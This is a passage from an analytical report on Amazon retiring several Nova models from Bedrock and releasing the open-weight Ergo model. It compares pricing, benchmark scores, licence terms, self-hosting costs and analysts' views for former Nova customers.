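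AWS's teaching material also depends on Canvas. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Real-world applications of Amazon Nova Canvas for interior design and product photography* republishes an AWS tutorial with Python code for furnishing rooms and staging products. The blog post about the hoodie has similar code for virtual try-on. Both examples now fail with an error if run unchanged. A developer could adapt much of the room and product code to Stability AI's tools, but the hoodie example needs a model that Bedrock does not have.

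No retailer or advertising agency appears to have published an account of replacing Canvas or Reel, so there are no public figures for how long the work took or how many pictures had to be redone. The closest comparison is Verint's move from Claude 3 Haiku, which involved text answers that people could mark right or wrong. A retailer can't mark image backgrounds that way, so its own designers would need to compare old and new pictures side by side.

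## What remained of Nova, and the arrival of Ergo

After the September retirements, ordinary Bedrock customers could apparently still use six Nova models: Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Nova Multimodal Embeddings, and the first-generation Pro, Lite and Micro. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model outside the Nova family. Ergo could replace Premier for some text work, but it cannot read images or produce pictures or video.

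### The surviving Nova products

AWS listed Nova 2 Lite as Active in November 2026. AWS's *Nova Pro* and *Nova Lite* gave the first-generation Pro and Lite the same status in August and September, and guptadeepak.com's *Amazon models* also lists Micro as active. In August, LLM Reference's *Amazon Nova 2 Pro* still described Nova 2 Pro as a restricted preview for Nova Forge customers.

The evidence is weaker for Nova 2 Sonic and the embedding model. Both were on AWS's list of Amazon models in March 2026, but AWS's general list of Bedrock models still included Canvas and Reel five weeks after their EOL date, so a listing doesn't reliably show that a model is still available. The Next Web's July report that Amazon would keep Nova 2 Sonic is better evidence for that model. Customers of either model can check its status by calling GetFoundationModel.

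Some of the EOL dates below come from AWS's model cards. Those marked "12-month rule" apply AWS's general minimum to the launch date.

| Product | Use | Last known status | No EOL before | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | Text from text, images and video | Active, November 2026 | December 2, 2026 | AWS |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Voice conversation | Still in development, July 2026 | December 2, 2026 (12-month rule) | The Next Web |
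| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | Search | Available, March 2026 | October 2026 (12-month rule) | AWS |
| Nova Pro | Text from text, images and video | Active, August 2026 | December 4, 2025 | AWS |
| Nova Lite | Text from text, images and video | Active, September 2026 | December 4, 2025 | AWS |
| Nova Micro | Text only | Active, September 2026 | December 2025 (12-month rule) | *Amazon models* |
| Nova 2 Pro | Difficult text work | Preview, August 2026 | No protection | LLM Reference |
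| Nova Forge | Building custom versions of Nova | Still in development, July 2026 | No model EOL date | The Next Web |
| Nova Act | Automating work in a web browser | Still in development, July 2026 | No model EOL date | The Next Web |

### How long an Active model will last

By December 5, 2026, every date in the table had passed, leaving customers with only the protection of the Legacy period, which lasts at least six months. If AWS gave notice for Nova 2 Lite on December 5, the model could reach EOL on June 5, 2027. A software company that signed a two-year contract that day for a product built on Nova 2 Lite would have AWS's assurance that the model would be available for only the first six months of the contract.

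The same six months apply to Pro, Lite and Micro, but AWS seems likely to retire them sooner. They launched with Canvas and Reel in December 2024. AWS already steers Lite and Pro users towards Nova 2 Lite in its migration guide, and The Next Web's list of products that Amazon would keep includes none of the three. A company with a working application on Nova Pro need not rush to move it, but building a new one on Pro would be unwise. Micro has no text-only successor in the second generation, so its users would probably have to move to Nova 2 Lite or another company's model.

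Retiring the embedding model would require customers who use it for search to convert their documents again. A search system compares the numbers the model produces for a question with those it produced for each document, and numbers from two different models aren't comparable. A law firm that had converted two million documents would have to convert them all again with the new model, even if its program needed only a new model ID.

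Nova 2 Pro was in preview, so its customers had no notice period or firm price. LLM Reference lists $1.38 per million input tokens and $11 per million output tokens, but the same entry describes the model as having no standard public token price.

### Why Nova Forge and Nova Act do not replace a retired model

Nova Forge lets a company add its own data while a Nova model is still in training, which can change the model more deeply than fine-tuning a finished one. According to eCommerceNews, customers start from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of training. They can also train the model on tasks in a simulated setting, rewarding it for good results. The finished model, which Amazon calls a "Novella", runs on Bedrock.

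Early customers included Booking.com, Reddit and Sony, according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025). AWS chief executive Matt Garman told Axios that customers kept asking for an advanced model that "actually just understands my data".

Forge does not help customers who have lost their model, because it needs a Nova model to start from. An online shop cannot recreate Canvas by training a Nova text model on its product photographs. A former Premier customer could in principle build a custom model for its contracts, but it would pay $100,000 a year and still depend on Amazon. It would also need to know whether a Novella, like an ordinary fine-tuned model, disappears when AWS retires its base model.

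Nova Act is for building agents that use websites by clicking buttons and filling in forms. Amazon (2025) reported 90 percent reliability in browser workflows that early customers had built. If that means nine runs in ten succeed, a travel agency that made 500 bookings a day this way would have 50 left for its staff to finish. An application that used Premier to summarize contracts would have no use for Act, because that work doesn't involve a browser.

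### Ergo's design, price and licence

Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's model and chip teams, introduced Ergo at re:Invent. It was the first model from Amazon Frontier Model Research, a team Amazon had assembled 11 months earlier, as Faisal reported in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (2026). Amazon therefore formed the team about two months before AWS gave notice for Premier. Ergo's release also supports Business Insider's July report that Amazon was moving staff and computing power to a new model.

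Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. Amazon divided much of the model into 256 smaller networks, called experts. For each token, Ergo selects eight of them, plus one shared expert, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts. Ergo can take in about a million tokens, like Nova 2 Lite, and can produce up to 128,000, twice as many as Nova 2 Lite.

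On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. DeSantis said this was not a promotional price, as Gillin reported in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026). The company in the earlier billing example would pay $160 a month for Ergo, compared with $500 for Premier and $80 for Nova 2 Lite with thinking off. Ergo is a reasoning model, so it may produce more output than Premier did. If output tripled, Ergo would cost $280 a month and Nova 2 Lite $180.

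The standard service produces more than 400 tokens per second. AWS also has a turbo mode that reaches 2,200, but in early December it was in limited preview and had no published price.

The licence allows anyone to run, change, fine-tune and redistribute Ergo without a fee, subject to conditions and an acceptable use policy, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The licence is Amazon's own, and Cornelißen points out in *Amazon Ergo* (2026) that it does not make the model open source. The main restriction applies to companies that sell access to Ergo as a service, which need a separate agreement with Amazon if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. An insurer that runs Ergo on its own claims would not need this agreement, however large it is.

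### How Ergo scored

Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo and 12 other models on 12 benchmarks. The table shows seven of them, with Kimi K3.1 Pro (a leading Chinese open-weight model) and two generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus for comparison. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | Software engineering | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 40.8 |
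| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | Very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 9.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Professional work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 45.6 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | Professional work | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 86.5 |

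In the keynote, DeSantis said that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close to them. That is fair for DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, where Ergo slightly beat Opus 5.5, but generous given Amazon's own tests, where Ergo trailed by 20 points on software engineering and scored about a third as much on very long tasks. Amazon kept the data for its own tests out of Ergo's training, so those tests may be a better guide to unfamiliar work than public benchmarks, though outsiders can't repeat them.

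DeSantis also said Ergo was ahead of the best models of a few months earlier. Amazon's figures support this well. Ergo beat both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 11 of the 12 benchmarks.

The exception was GDPval-AA, on which five of the other seven open-weight models scored higher than Ergo, although the scores were close. GDPval-AA is one of the three tests of professional work, so it is among the most relevant to former Premier customers. On another of the three, Briefcase-AA, Ergo came second among the open-weight models. Its advantage in programming therefore does not guarantee that it will summarise contracts better than a cheaper model.

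Artificial Analysis gave Ergo 38 on its overall index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. Nova 2 Lite scored 21 in the comparison with Opus 5 mentioned earlier, possibly on a different version of the index. Ergo is probably stronger than Nova 2 Lite for text, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Amazon's strongest claims for Ergo are about speed and cost. On AI SWE, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Rundown AI reports that AWS puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, but warns that a lower pass rate could reduce the savings.

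By a rough calculation, 100 tasks at those prices would cost $141 with Ergo and about $1,410 with Opus 5.5, but Ergo would fail about 35 of them and Opus about 15. Ergo would therefore save roughly $1,270, or about $64 for each of its 20 extra failures. Opus could easily be cheaper overall if an engineer needs an hour to find and fix each failure, but Ergo would be cheaper if an automatic test catches the failure and a second attempt usually works.

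### Ergo as a successor to the retired models

Ergo arrived 78 days after Premier's EOL date and 62 days after the EOL date for Canvas and Reel. Customers who had already switched to another model would have to migrate again to adopt Ergo.

Ergo makes most sense for companies that used Premier for programming or for long tasks with software tools, since Amazon designed it for both. Amazon also suggests it for legal teams checking documents against a policy and for analysts looking for errors in data. These uses suit material that is already text.

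Ergo cannot read scanned forms, screenshots or videos, all of which Premier accepted. An insurer that receives photographs of damaged cars would need Nova 2 Lite or another model that accepts images. It could have that model describe each photograph and pass the text to Ergo, but the description might omit an important dent. For most claims that combine text and images, using a single model that accepts both would be simpler.

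Language could be another obstacle. The *Ergo* page on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site where Amazon published the weights, lists English as the model's language. Premier and the other Nova understanding models worked in more than 200. Ergo may still handle other languages reasonably well, but a company that answers customers in Portuguese should test that first.

Ergo is a text-only model, so it also cannot replace Canvas, Reel, the first Nova Sonic or the Omni preview. At most, it could write prompts for an image or video model.

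Ergo's Bedrock model card needs checking for where AWS offers the model and whether Bedrock can fine-tune it. Location matters to a hospital or bank that must keep data in a particular country. The licence permits fine-tuning, and DeSantis encouraged customers to train Ergo further, but Bedrock may not offer that training. A company without machines large enough to train Ergo would need AWS or another supplier to do it.

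Amazon can also retire Ergo from Bedrock. Ergo comes under the newer lifecycle policy, so customers should check whether the model's notice period is six months or only 45 days.

### Keeping a copy of the model

If AWS removes Ergo from Bedrock, customers who have downloaded the weights can keep using it, which was impossible with Premier, Canvas or Reel. DeSantis presented this as a reason to choose the model. He said that most competitive open-weight models come from China and that customers worried about "continuity of supply, security and new regulations" (Mzekandaba, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, 2026).

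A downloaded copy does not run by itself, and Ergo is very large. The smallest official version is 626 gigabytes, and the instructions for running it start at a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 or H200 chips. A customer would pay between $400,000 and $500,000 for a machine of that kind, as Gupta reported in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. Ergo needs so many chips because of their limited memory. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so four of them could not store even the smallest version. The most precise version, at 2.22 terabytes, would not fit in an eight-chip H200 server. (Hugging Face labels Ergo as having 598 billion parameters, probably because the compressed files pack two parameters into each stored number. It is the same 1.1-trillion-parameter model.)

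For most former Nova customers, buying a server would make no financial sense. Spread over four years, a $400,000 machine costs about $8,300 a month before electricity and staff. That is 52 times the $160 the company in the billing example would pay on Bedrock. Renting is more flexible but not necessarily cheap. Gupta cites a test by the technical site ComputingForGeeks, which rented an eight-chip server and found that running Ergo on it cost about twice as much as using Bedrock.

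Ergo may also run more slowly on other hardware, because Amazon optimised it for its own chips. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easy the model would be to run elsewhere at first. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) concluded that the model's size would make it hard to run on a company's own premises. Customers can use vLLM or SGLang, two common programs for running open-weight models, but will probably not get the 400 tokens per second that AWS advertises.

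A cheaper precaution is to use Ergo on Bedrock and store a copy of the weights. If AWS announced a retirement, the company could run the copy on a rented server while it tested a replacement. It should try this once in advance, because a team that has never started the model may need days to get it working. A fine-tuned version needs its own backup, since the public download would not contain the company's changes.

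Customers could also move to another company that hosts Ergo. Most large cloud providers would need Amazon's agreement to sell this service because they earn more than $20 million a year, but smaller hosts would not. Open weights therefore give the most protection to customers that can run the model themselves and the least to those that need a large provider.

A company with the weights could still be running Ergo in 2030, but the model's programming knowledge would date from 2026 unless someone trained it further. That may be acceptable for sorting invoices, but it would be a growing problem for writing software with new tools.

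### Amazon's plans and the analysts' views

Amazon appears to have said little about Nova at re:Invent 2026. The Rundown AI, citing The Register, reported DeSantis's acknowledgment that a year had passed since the last Nova release and that customers had been asking awkward questions about Amazon's models. The year without a release suggests that Nova 2 Pro and Omni had still not become generally available. Amazon does not appear to have announced a third generation of Nova or the end of the family.

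Ergo's name and timing give customers some reason to doubt Nova's future. Amazon gave its most important model of the year a new brand and a different kind of licence, and a new research group built it. Nova 2 Lite may continue for years as a cheap model that reads images, which Ergo cannot do, but Amazon has published no plan that a company choosing a model for a long project could rely on.

The company was clearer about why it wanted an open-weight model. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told GeekWire that there was no competitive, viable one from the United States, according to Gupta. Wood also said many customers wanted control and the ability to train a model on their own data. Gupta cites some evidence of demand from the research firm Futurum, where 42 percent of businesses surveyed were using open-weight models in production, mostly for routine or sensitive jobs.

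*Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes two analysts who judged the strategy differently. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had deliberately chosen to compete on cost and efficiency, and had to "take a step backwards" before it could advance. That fairly describes 2026, when Amazon withdrew several models before it had anything new to sell. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester was less impressed. He said that Ergo kept Amazon in the competition but "doesn't leapfrog anyone", and that Amazon often makes its own version of services it already sells.

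Haranas reported in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) that Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio, a company that sells AWS services, saw Ergo as confirmation that the industry was moving towards open-weight models. Gurunathan also expected smaller models to become more important, which is a point against relying on one as large as Ergo.

Anderson's argument is persuasive for Amazon, which can profit from hosting Ergo even if Ergo is not the best model, but it offers less reassurance to customers. Amazon also emphasised low prices when it launched Nova in 2024, yet neither Canvas nor Reel stayed on Bedrock for two full years.
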